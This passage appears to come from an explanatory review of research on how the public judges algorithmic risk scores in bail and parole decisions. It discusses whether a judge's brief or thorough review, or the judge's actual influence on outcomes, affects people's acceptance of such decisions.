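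The evidence is mixed. A 2018 study by Ric Simmons, cited by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people were skeptical of judges who use predictive algorithms. In a Pew survey from the same year, also reported in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 56 percent of Americans considered it unacceptable to use an algorithm to assess the risk of people up for parole, and 42 percent considered it acceptable. People may object to risk scores in general and still see nothing wrong with a particular ruling once they read that a judge reviewed it.

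### Does the judge have to make a difference?

None of these experiments tests whether acceptance depends on the judge's actual influence. The comparison of brief and thorough reviews comes closest, but it varies the judge's effort, and a judge can study each file for an hour and still agree with the algorithm every time. To test influence, researchers could tell some participants that the judge departs from one recommendation in four and others that the judge departs from one in a thousand, while keeping the defendant's outcome the same. So far the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a judge who does very little can be enough for people to accept the decision.

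People do seem to care what a tool does when they know about it. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) compared kinds of bail algorithm using about 580 responses. The kind of algorithm accounted for 24 percent of the variation in fairness ratings that the other factors left unexplained, while political leaning accounted for 1 percent on the same measure. Participants who read about a brief review may have assumed that a judge would still notice a bad recommendation. If so, they might change their minds after learning how rarely a hurried judge can check one.

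The 2026 result gives a court that mainly wants public acceptance little reason to pay for longer hearings and fuller files, since a brief review apparently wins as much acceptance from most people. Defendants may be harder to reassure than online participants, who have usually never depended on such a review. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) found that people who had attended a bail hearing tended to see some uses of algorithms in bail decisions as less fair than other people did.
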